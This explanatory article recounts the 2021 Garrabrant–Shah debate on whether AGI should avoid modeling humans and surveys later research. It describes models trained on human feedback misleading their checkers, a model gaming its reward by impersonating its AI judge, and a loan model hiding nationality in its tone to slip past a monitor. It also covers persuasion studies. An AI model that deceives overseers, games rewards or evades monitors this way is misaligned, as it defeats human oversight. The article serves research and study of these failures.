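# Garrabrant and Shah on whether AGI should avoid modeling humans

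## The 2021 conversation and the ideas it assumes

AI alignment is the problem of building powerful AI systems that try to do what their operators want or, more broadly, systems whose use turns out well for the world. Much of the work on it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Many proposals for making an AGI safe involve teaching it a lot about what people want, how they reason, and what they will accept as a good answer. Some researchers worry that this is a mistake, because a system that understands people well could also deceive them more easily.

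On 28 February 2021, Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discussed that worry before an online audience. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Shah worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality facilitated, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Rob Bensinger's edited transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), appeared on 4 August on the discussion forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

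### How the conversation came about

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made the original case for caution about AGI designs that model people two years before the conversation, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which MIRI carried on its blog on 22 February 2019. Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote the post; as Garrabrant told the audience, "I ranted at Ramana, and then he wrote the post." They gave several reasons, including that such a system may learn to produce work that merely looks good, and asked for more engineering research on designs that don't model people. In its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019), MIRI presented this as advice about what the field should prioritize and highlighted the practical point that modeling people is worth doing very well or not at all, so a team should probably choose early.

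Few people took the advice. LessWrong's members vote each year on older posts, and when the results for 2019 came out on 1 February 2021, the post ranked about 76th of 116 among voters with high reputation scores. One commenter was sad and surprised, and considered it one of the five or so most important posts of the past five years for people in AI safety. Garrabrant was also sad, but not surprised. He had been promoting the idea at conferences for a few years, and he thought the main problem was that neither he nor the post offered a workable alternative. He then sketched a plan, which he admitted was unrealistic, built around an AI that does science and engineering without relying on any models of humans.

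Shah answered that he would certainly be more excited with an alternative in mind, though he doubted that the idea was tractable at all. The two debated in the comments whether training an AI with human feedback gives it a reason to learn about humans. Garrabrant also restated his motive, saying he now thought the real difficulty was drawing a boundary between safe and dangerous reasoning about people. Another reader offered to arrange a facilitated talk, and both accepted. The announcement, *Scott and Rohin doublecrux on AI with human models* (2021), went up on 20 February. A double crux is an exercise in which two people who disagree look for a belief that both their opinions depend on.

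When a reader complained that the transcript ignored the commercial incentives of AI developers, Shah replied that he and Garrabrant probably agreed about those, and that they had met to resolve their own disagreements, not to explain things to an audience. They therefore pass over what they agree on and rely on technical ideas that they seldom define.

### The question and the two answers

Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about whether alignment researchers should put more effort into approaches that do not require highly capable AI systems to do much modeling of people. Neither claimed that every human model is dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant had written that they did not intend their arguments to be decisive. In the talk, Garrabrant gave a moderate probability to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a small but non-negligible probability to the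 claim that such systems could be enough to "save the world". Shah accepted that some tasks bring an AI so close to manipulating people that perhaps nobody should build systems for them. Manipulation here means getting people to believe or do something by exploiting how they think, against what they would want on reflection. Shah also preferred to describe human modeling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10, and Garrabrant accepted this.

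Shah summarized both positions for his newsletter and posted the draft under the transcript. In his summary, Garrabrant sees two quite different risks: an AI that models people may manipulate them, and an AI that people oversee poorly may learn the wrong way of thinking. Garrabrant thinks both deserve some effort and that avoiding human models is by far the more neglected. Shah thinks it much less likely that any plausible path to success involves very little human modeling, so he wants a lot more work on oversight. He would still push AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but he considers that roughly independent of technical research, at least for now.

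Oversight is the main consideration against Garrabrant's proposal throughout the talk. It means people checking, with or without AI help, what a system does and how it reasons. (Garrabrant often calls all of this "transparency", although the term usually means methods for inspecting a system's internal reasoning.) A system whose reasoning people check is likely to learn about those people, because doing so helps it pass their checks. Ruling out human models therefore means giving up much of this oversight, which is a serious loss if, like Shah, one expects oversight to make AI much safer.

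A system that knows nothing about people may also be bad at many useful jobs. Shah noted in his summary that the conversation mostly did not discuss this problem. It was the central point of a comment he wrote on the original post in 2019, and understanding that comment requires the idea of value learning.

### Human models, value learning and CIRL

A human model is any representation inside an AI system of how people think, behave or judge, whether programmers built it in or the system learned it. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is a program that reads descriptions of outcomes and accurately predicts whether a person would approve of each. They distinguished this approval from what people actually want on reflection, since the two can differ. Suppose somebody writes a thousand descriptions of the same bad outcome and runs the predictor on all of them. The description that scores best is the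 one most likely to persuade a person to approve of the outcome, so the same model can be used to please people or to manipulate them. A program can reach a very high level at the board game Go by playing against itself, and Garrabrant gave this as an example of an AI with no model of humans.

Value learning means having an AI infer what people want from their behavior, their statements or their feedback. Its appeal is that nobody has to write down the whole goal in advance. But people are not optimal at achieving their goals, and nobody knows exactly how they fall short, as Filan (2020) explained when introducing an interview with Shah. If someone loses a game of chess, a system that assumes people always play perfectly would have to conclude that she wanted to lose. Shah had worked on this problem in a 2019 paper, in which he and his co-authors tried to learn people's biases and goals at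 the same time. He describes his doctoral work as building systems that can assist a user without knowing at first what the user wants.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, treats value learning as a game for two players. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed it in 2016. The human knows the reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. The AI starts out uncertain about the function and has to learn it by interacting with the human. For example, a kitchen robot might at first think its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If she takes down the teapot, the robot concludes that she probably wants tea and fetches the tea leaves. But she might only fill the kettle, which she could do for either drink, and then the robot may do better to ask than to guess.

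Shah's 2019 comment applied the same idea to AI systems in general. An AI could in principle have any of an enormous number of goals or behaviors, and each bit of information about what people want halves that number. The most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, and such systems will understand people very well. Kumar and Garrabrant's advice would therefore artificially limit how useful an AI could be.

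In the talk, Shah was willing to defend using CIRL-style systems for fairly bounded tasks, though with less confidence than he had about IDA. He rejected the most ambitious sort of value learning, in which a system infers all of human values and then optimizes the universe for them, and said that to his knowledge Russell did not like that plan either.

### IDA, HCH and debate

IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2016 and 2017. Suppose a person with a few weak AI helpers has to calculate how much paint a house needs. She asks one for the area of the walls (200 square meters), another for the area of the doors and windows (30), and a third how far a liter goes (10 square meters). From their answers she works out that the house needs 17 liters. In the distillation step, developers collect many such questions and answers and train a new AI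 to go straight from question to answer. In the amplification step, they give the person copies of the new AI as helpers, which lets her take on harder questions, such as the cost of renovating the whole street. The cycle then repeats. Garrabrant saw the purpose as getting an AI's abilities from a human-like method, which overseers can follow and have some reason to trust, rather than from a blind search resembling evolution.

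HCH is the ideal that IDA approximates. The letters stand for "humans consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, and so does the thing. There is no trained AI in it. Each helper is a further copy of the same person, with helpers of her own, and the copies branch out into a tree. As an equation:

HCH(question) = Person(question, HCH)

The right-hand side is the answer the person gives when she is free to consult HCH. Written this way, the definition is circular. If every copy passed the paint question down unchanged and repeated whatever came back, "17 liters" would satisfy the equation and so would "a million". Garrabrant said in the question period that this can be fixed by sending a budget down with each question. Each copy gets a smaller budget than whoever asked it, for example half as much, and a copy with no budget left has to answer alone. The chain then ends, and only one answer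 satisfies the equation.

Debate rests on similar principles. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. If one system defends a long mathematical proof and the other attacks it, the judge might be unable to check the whole proof. But if the attacker points to line 12, the judge need only check that line. They hoped that honest argument would be the best way to win, because an opponent would be ready to expose each flaw.

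Garrabrant opened the conversation by saying that most AI safety plans seemed to him close to either Christiano's IDA or Russell's CIRL, and that both had pushed the field towards human models. He also told the audience that IDA was among the best plans he had seen. He suspected that neither he nor Shah had managed to put its strongest case, and Shah acknowledged that Christiano might have a better one. Where the two agree about IDA's weaknesses, their criticisms may therefore not apply to the strongest version of the case for it.

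### Feedback and mutual information

Results-based feedback is a training signal that judges only the final answer or outcome. Process-level feedback also judges how the system got there. For example, a pupil might reach the correct answer of 17 liters through two mistakes that cancel out. A teacher who marks only the answer gives full marks, while one who also reads the working catches both mistakes. But marking the working reveals more about the teacher. Anyone with the measurements would mark 17 as correct, whereas marks for clear and convincing working depend partly on what this teacher finds clear and convincing, and a pupil who sees enough of them will learn her tastes.

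To talk about how much an AI picks up about people in this way, the two men borrowed a quantity from information theory. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If a friend watches the toss and always reports it truthfully, her report removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between toss and report is 1 bit. If she reports on some other coin, the mutual information is 0. If she is right nine times in ten, whichever way the coin lands, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

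Garrabrant pictured an AI as a gray box, with some features visible from outside, and wondered whether an inspector could tell if the contents shared information with what people do. Donald Hobson, in the audience, thought mutual information alone was too low a bar, because people are physical objects and even a system that knows only physics shares some information with them. He suggested measuring the information still shared once physics and other background facts about the universe are given. In the coin example, two friends' truthful reports of the same toss share one bit, but they share none given the toss, because someone who saw it learns nothing about one report from hearing the other. Garrabrant replied that he had never meant mutual information as the actual test. It requires a probability distribution over the things being compared, and he considered it intractable to compute.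 He wanted something he called "logical mutual information", which he said nobody had invented yet.

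## An AI that designs a transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant built much of *Thoughts on Human Models* on one imagined project. A new city needs a mass transit system, and engineers have an AGI that can design one. They are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) on data about a made-up city, then about stranger ones to check that it still works. The designs look sensible and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence. Should the engineers now feed in the real city's data and build what the system proposes?

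Kumar and Garrabrant would be more willing to do so if the system had no model of humans. They gave several reasons, and Shah replied to each in February 2021.

### Why a good-looking design can be weak evidence

The city needs a good design, but the engineers can check only whether a design looks good to them. People's approval can differ from what they want even when no AI exploits the difference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions without holding a real opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. In two sets of ratings of the kind developers use to train language models, excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

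An AI that knows about tunnels and traffic but not about its reviewers has no special way to make a bad design look good, so the reviewers' approval is decent evidence that its design is good. An AI that also knows about its reviewers may have produced a design that appeals to them without being good, especially if such a design is easier to find than a good one.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of candidate designs are good, and that good designs pass review 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a design is good once it has passed:

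odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of good designs ÷ pass rate of bad designs)

Before the review, the odds that a design is good are 1 to 9. If bad designs pass 5% of the time, the review multiplies the odds by 18, so the odds that a passing design is good are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the system knows enough about the reviewers to get bad designs through 50% of the time, the multiplier drops to 1.8 and the probability to 17%, even though the reviewers would be just as pleased with the design.

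Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an independent audit, in which the auditors' judgment shares little mutual information with the system's outputs. A program that checks formal proofs is about as independent as an auditor can be, but it can't check a transit plan. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to an exam. A student's mark is a fairly good measure of what she knows if she has learned the subject, but if she has studied only past exams, it measures how good she is at passing exams, and the higher the mark, the less it reveals about her grasp of the subject.

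Leaving out human models would not completely solve the problem. If reviewers reject a strange design, the engineers will debug the system and try again until they see something they like, and this favors versions of the system that fool them. Suppose every version produces only bad designs, and reviewers approve each design with a probability of 5%. A team that looks at one design from each of ten versions has a 40% chance of approving at least one bad design.

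Training can apply the same pressure far more often. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for example, researchers at OpenAI collected up to 60,000 human judgments for a task and trained a "reward model" to predict them. They then used the reward model to score two million of a language model's attempts, and adjusted the language model towards whatever scored well. This method, now standard, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kumar and Garrabrant call the pressure from repeated debugging "outer-loop" optimization and the pressure inside training "in-loop" optimization. They consider in-loop optimization much more worrying because it acts on the system much more often.

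Shah agreed that, all else being equal, fewer independent audits mean more risk. But he thought this mattered far less than getting the training scheme right, which makes the system more likely to be aligned. In the invented example, if learning about people raised the share of good designs from 10% to 60%, a passing design would be good with probability 73%, even though half of the bad ones still passed. That beats the 67% from the system that had no information about its reviewers. The two probabilities would be equal if the share rose to only about 53%. Whether human models make the city safer therefore depends on how much they improve the designs, and Kumar and Garrabrant gave no estimate of that. Shah wished that posts like theirs would make a full case for expected impact instead of "gesturing vaguely at ways things could go poorly".

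Shah also doubted that a fully independent audit is possible. The audit checks whether the design matches what people want. A system that meets that standard has information about what people want, and he would already call that something of a human model.

### Experiments on training for approval

If the audit argument is right, training a model to win approval should make its mistakes harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the question-answering task, one based on people's verdicts about this kind of question and one based on general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest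 available tests, because a pilot study had shown that human checkers mostly rely on a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output was produced before or after RLHF training.

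| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. Some answers now cited invented statistics, and some faulty programs had become harder to read while passing every test the checkers wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This comparison is the closest to what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

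The findings on passages have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the passage, so the model could only learn to sound right. When they repeated the training for the general reward with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the particular model. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment. They found milder faults in the programming experiment, but would be "somewhat surprised" if these explained most of the effect.

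Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because real people with little time cannot check long articles either. That is true of many overseers, but it limits the finding to cases where neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth.

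Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that production systems optimized on users' feedback have acted on it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a related public failure from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

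A more recent experiment avoids the problem of the missing passages by using competition-style mathematics, where the question contains everything needed to find the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Shah, trained a Gemini model on such problems. A weaker AI judged each solution, and the team used the true answers only for measurement. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept climbing and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Among other tricks, the model had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, which it did about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. In-loop optimization can therefore corrupt an audit even when the system could have learned to give better answers instead.

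The same experiment also supports Shah's preference for improving oversight. The team added a critic trained to convince the judge that a solution was wrong, as in the debate proposal. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer collapsed. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the team trained on the true answers. But this worked only with a word limit on the critic, which otherwise won almost every exchange by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues also caution that their judge was an AI similar to the one it judged, and that an AI judge may be much worse at telling sound arguments from persuasive ones when no answer is verifiably right, which is much closer to the situation with a transit plan than with a mathematics problem.

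### Bugs in a system that knows people

The argument from bugs makes the more hopeful assumption that the engineers have a sound theory of how to build a safe AGI, but they then make an ordinary mistake in implementing it. The faulty system will still act on the information it has. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer it to have little information about human preferences, because an error that depends on what people want can hurt them more than one that doesn't. In their toy example, someone gets the sign of the objective wrong, so the system pursues the opposite of what its builders intended. With this bug, a puzzle solver would fail at puzzles, while a system whose objective described human values would pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

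OpenAI had an accident of this kind during the work behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The researchers were training a model to continue excerpts from books in a "positive and happy" way, while a penalty kept it close to natural language. The best possible outcome of such training has this form:

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The number β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its original style. Suppose two continuations are equally natural, but one has a reward of 2 and the other −2. If β is 1, training makes the better one about 55 times as likely as the worse one. If somebody flips the sign of the reward, training makes the worse one about 55 times as likely as the better one. A reward model that distinguishes good from bad more precisely also makes the flipped version more precise at finding bad continuations.

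A change to the code did flip that sign. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to produce negative sentiment in natural language. The instructions had told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested that any rater should be able to halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

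Shah was not persuaded that a wrong sign would be a disaster in an AGI. He thought it would be very bad if developers built a general-purpose optimizer and gave it a mathematical description of human values that they could never correct. But he did not find that picture of AGI at all compelling, and he knew of no other in which such a mistake would matter so much. The OpenAI case shows that developers make this mistake and that knowledge of human preferences makes it worse. It does not refute his objection, however, because the team slept through the entire run and could still deal with the result in the morning.

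Shah did accept Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about manipulation. It concerns things that nobody would ask a transit system to do, such as breaking into secure computers, hiding its activity, or manipulating the people in charge. A good psychological model would help with all of these, because the system could work out which mistakes its overseers are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that only a small change in design separates a system that models people accurately from one that uses its models to manipulate them.

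There is now good evidence that AI systems have much of the ability this would take. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

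This advantage seems to come from the AI's speed and volume, which complicates the 2019 argument. An AI typically replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So an AI might overwhelm its reviewers with claims about tunnels without any subtle psychology, and keeping it ignorant of people might protect them less than Kumar and Garrabrant hoped. Limiting how much it can write might protect them more, as the word limit did in the mathematics experiment. Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, but a city might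 already have started digging by then.

These experiments measure ability rather than inclination, because the researchers told the AI systems to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured the two separately in a study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. It found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behavior. Even in the milder condition, where the researchers did not tell the model to use such techniques, they gave it a hidden goal to pursue. Neither study shows whether a system with an honest assignment would start manipulating people on its own.

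Kumar and Garrabrant had three smaller worries. One was that if an AGI cares about what people value, others can extort concessions from it by threatening those values. Shah replied that threats against an AI hurt you only if it is aligned with you, and that he would definitely choose alignment. A reader objected that an aligned system might still respond to threats in an exploitable way. Shah answered that people would want such a system to be cautious, so giving in to an enormous demand without consulting them would itself be a failure of alignment.

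Another worry was that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Shah thought this mattered mostly if alignment fails, because otherwise people would presumably stop it fairly quickly. The last worry was that a system built to predict people, who pursue goals, might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this added little risk, and Shah doubted that it necessarily added any.

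### What the system loses by knowing less

Shah's main objection in 2019 was about usefulness. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of possible behaviors. Suppose that the city could build any of 1,024 networks, and that the budget and the geology supply 3 of the 10 bits needed to pick one. That leaves 128 networks. The other 7 bits might depend on where people live, how far they will walk to a stop, and how much they mind changing trains. An AI without that information has to pick blindly among the 128, only one of which is what the city wants.

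The system also has to interpret its bits of information about people correctly. A preference for plans with few side effects provides a few bits, but Shah worried that an AI might treat it as settling the whole question and never act. He granted that the audit argument counts slightly against his view. He also doubted that an AI with so little information about people could carry out a decisive act that might justify the sacrifice.

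Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. A transit system is for people, and they admit that it seems difficult to specify the task without modeling humans at all. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. They add that explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about, and that modeling humans may be the best way to perform well at some tasks. Nobody could therefore fully follow their advice, even in their own example.

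Engineers might still follow it in part. The seven missing bits are about passengers, while the audit argument is about reviewers, and a system could learn from passenger counts and walking distances without seeing a reviewer's verdict. But much of what is true of impatient or easily impressed passengers is also true of reviewers. By 2021, the difficulty of drawing such a boundary had become Garrabrant's main reason for wanting to keep out all reasoning about people.

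## A physics AI trained by human overseers

A physics AI might not need to know anything about people, unlike the designer of a transit system, which has to suit its passengers. Suppose developers use IDA to train an AI to invent better transistors, with people checking how it reasons. Transistors don't depend on human psychology, but the AI could still learn a good deal about its overseers. Garrabrant and Shah spent much of their conversation on whether it would, and on how much that matters.

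Garrabrant's argument starts from what overseers can check. He thought it very hard to draw a line that separates all good behavior from all bad behavior, but the line only has to exclude the bad behavior while allowing enough good behavior to get the world through the most dangerous period. Letting an AI think about transistors, scanners and quantum computers, but never about people, might be such a line. It rules out a lot of harmless thought, but people might be able to enforce it on a system much more capable than themselves.

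He guessed that after 20 years of serious work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope that they could tell whether a system that thinks about people is manipulating them or doing honest work. Both a good teacher and a con artist consider what the listener already believes and will find convincing. If such thoughts are banned, an inspector who finds one can stop the system. But an inspector of a system that needs them to satisfy its overseers will find them every day and have to work out what each one is for.

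Human modeling can be "close" to manipulation in two senses. A system that models people might be likely to start manipulating them, or overseers might be unable to tell whether it is modeling people or manipulating them. Garrabrant believed both, but by 2021 he cared mostly about the second. He accepted that an AI is less likely to start manipulating people if they appear only in its training and not in its task, but he tentatively suspected that such an AI would not be much easier to oversee.

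### Whether the task or the feedback matters more

Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a system's work gets closer to manipulation, though he was much more optimistic about oversight in general. He mainly argued that the amount of human modeling depends primarily on the task, and much less on where the feedback comes from. An AI that improves transistors will mostly learn about transistors, or perhaps about how people think about them, while an AI that sells things has to learn about customers, whoever trains it. He therefore saw no conflict between using IDA and steering AI away from manipulation.

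Garrabrant replied that IDA draws on more than people's knowledge of physics. Suppose people have a knack for solving differential equations that they can't write down as code, and that nothing about this knack is specifically human. An AI that learned only the knack would learn nothing about people. But under IDA, people also oversee the work, and what they notice, trust or let pass is specifically human, even when the work is physics.

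Shah then restated the point in a way that changed his own mind. Results-based feedback, like a mark for a pupil's final answer, can be fairly independent of whoever gives it. Process-level feedback could be equally independent only if there were a correct way to give it that didn't depend on human judgment. As far as he could see there isn't one, so the AI will pick up information about its overseers from the feedback. He said later in the talk that he had not appreciated this at the start and had been making a stronger claim. Neither man was excited about IDA without process-level feedback, so dropping it was not an attractive solution. Shah said that debate without it would be something like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that masters board games by playing against itself.

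He guessed that process-level feedback would multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, but add only about 1% in sales or marketing. He made up the ten, and he gave no starting amounts. With some invented ones, the guess looks like this:

| System | Information about people, results-based feedback only | With process-level feedback added |
|---|---|---|
| Physics AI | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
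| Marketing AI | 90,000 bits | 90,900 bits |

On these numbers, the overseers reveal the same 900 bits about themselves in both cases. Shah's claim about tasks still holds, because the physics AI has only about a ninetieth as much information about people as the marketing AI. But nine-tenths of that information is now about its overseers. Garrabrant similarly suspected that feedback might bring a system closer to manipulation even where it hardly changes the mutual information.

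After this concession, Shah was "a little bit more interested" in avoiding human models, because process-level feedback might bring unnecessary risks. He still would not put resources into avoiding them.

### Predicting people and manipulating them

In the comment thread before the talk, Garrabrant and Shah had argued about what IDA teaches an AI to do. Garrabrant said that predicting a person across a wide range of questions is very similar to manipulating her, so he thought that training an AI to predict her gives it an incentive to learn how to manipulate her, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. Shah agreed that the two tasks require many of the same skills, but he doubted that an incentive matters much in practice if training never acts on it.

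The details of IDA give Shah's doubt some support. Each new AI learns to match the answers of a person with AI helpers. The match improves if the new AI gets better at predicting her, or if the helpers make her easier to predict, for instance by confusing her until she answers "I don't know" to everything. Garrabrant himself pointed out that IDA adjusts only the new AI and treats the helpers as fixed, so it does not directly reward confusing her. But the new AI becomes a helper in the next cycle, and he thought that after enough cycles, training might still put some pressure on the helpers to confuse her.

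Garrabrant said his mind could be changed by evidence that IDA gives an AI no reason to predict people in general, or that predicting people is far enough from manipulating them. Shah did not fully claim either. He thought no method could make knowledge of people completely useless to an AI, which could learn something just from the fact that people had decided to build it. This was one reason he preferred to talk about a scale.

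A physics AI's position on the scale may depend on how strictly its overseers follow a procedure. Garrabrant told the audience that IDA, properly understood, should work almost as well if "well-intentioned aliens" replaced all the humans inside it. The overseers supply a method for breaking problems into parts, and most of the human values come from whoever uses the finished system. Aliens could break up a physics problem just as well as humans. They could also break up a social problem, asking humans only for facts about society. If he is right, process-level feedback need not contain much that is specifically human, and IDA might produce a physics AI on the safe side of his line.

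Donald Hobson objected that aliens would not understand English, and that even people who are only solving equations reveal other things about themselves. Garrabrant agreed that such leaks exist in theory, but hoped that a system could watch for them and get far enough before they did harm. Joe Collman, also in the audience, doubted that people would stick to the procedure. Someone inside a vast HCH tree who is asked whether she likes bananas might explain how to save lives instead. Garrabrant joked that he wouldn't build an HCH out of Collman, then. That is a fair answer, but it means that the choice of overseers matters, so they are less interchangeable than the alien example suggests.

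### Unguided reasoning and unreadable motives

Developers could avoid all this by giving the physics AI no feedback on its reasoning. It would then have to discover how to reason by trial and error, which Garrabrant compared to running evolution. The AI might think in an alien way that nobody understands, and might contain parts with goals of their own. With human guidance, its reasoning would be more familiar, but overseers could no longer enforce a ban on thinking about people. Garrabrant first suggested that the guided system might be riskier, then withdrew the comparison. He thought the risks were different in kind, was not satisfied with any existing plan, and wanted researchers to keep both options open.

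Whether that is good advice depends on how likely each plan is to work. Shah thought IDA was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as a plan without human models. If IDA has a 30% chance, the other plan has less than 0.3%, and pursuing both raises the chance that at least one succeeds to only about 30.2%, assuming their outcomes are independent. For a pessimist who gives each plan 5%, pursuing both nearly doubles the chance of success, to 9.75%.

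Garrabrant and Shah attributed much of this gap to transparency, in Garrabrant's loose sense of the word. Shah expected an AI to learn some things about its overseers, but he thought the overseers would have enough ways to stop it from manipulating them. They could train it on deliberately difficult cases, look inside it for a "deception neuron", and check what it would have done in other situations. He also had some hope, with many caveats, that AI systems usually learn what their developers intended. Researchers have since tried several of these ideas.

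### Feedback on steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed how an AI learns from feedback on its steps. Shah is the paper's senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase its own reward plus all later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be:

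ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

Suppose the physics AI first chooses a test for its theory and then reports how the theory did. An overseer rates a demanding test 0.8 and a lax one 0.7, without noticing that the lax test is impossible to fail. The theory then scores 0.4 on the demanding test and 1.0 on the lax one. Ordinary training adds the rating and the score, so it favors the lax test by 1.7 to 1.2. MONA compares only the overseer's ratings, so it favors the demanding test. This works only if the overseer prefers the better test, though she doesn't need to detect the trick.

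*MONA* describes an experiment with invented loan applications. A Gemini model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewrite alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitoring AI penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that the same finances left an English teacher "very little disposable income". The monitoring AI rarely penalized these rewrites, and the model made better decisions than it could have made without knowing nationality. Under MONA, the model did about as well as possible without that information, and changing an applicant's nationality made no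 difference.

Garrabrant had used almost the same example in 2021. Developers who want an AI to assign credit scores without racial bias can check whether its last layer reveals an applicant's race, and train the AI until it no longer does. He wanted a much better version of that "for thinking about humans". In the loan experiment, information got past a monitor that read every word the model wrote. Farquhar and colleagues exposed it by changing the nationality and running the model again. They could do this because nationality is a single label, but nobody can swap out everything a physics AI knows about its overseers.

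MONA also leaves in place the incentive that worried Garrabrant most. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the AI can still gain by making an overseer think that its current step will turn out well. MONA therefore does not prevent flattery. It also relies more on human judgment, because approval must not depend on what actually happens. When the team based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. By Shah's reasoning in 2021, if an AI gets less feedback from results and more from overseers, a larger share of what it learns should be about the overseers. A physics AI might also lose some of its best ideas, since overseers will not approve of a discovery that looks like a mistake. The paper's example is a move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that baffled top Go players until the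 game was over.

### Looking for people and deception inside a model

Garrabrant's credit-score example concerned a system's internals, which researchers can now examine with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect some fact from a model's internal activity. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' demographic groups with 100% accuracy from layers in the first half of each model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a model's guesses about its user, such as the gender of someone who enjoys lifting heavy weights, back to individual neurons. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a way to read and change a model's picture of its user. The method covers 13 attributes, including how much the user trusts AI, which could help a system mislead an overseer.

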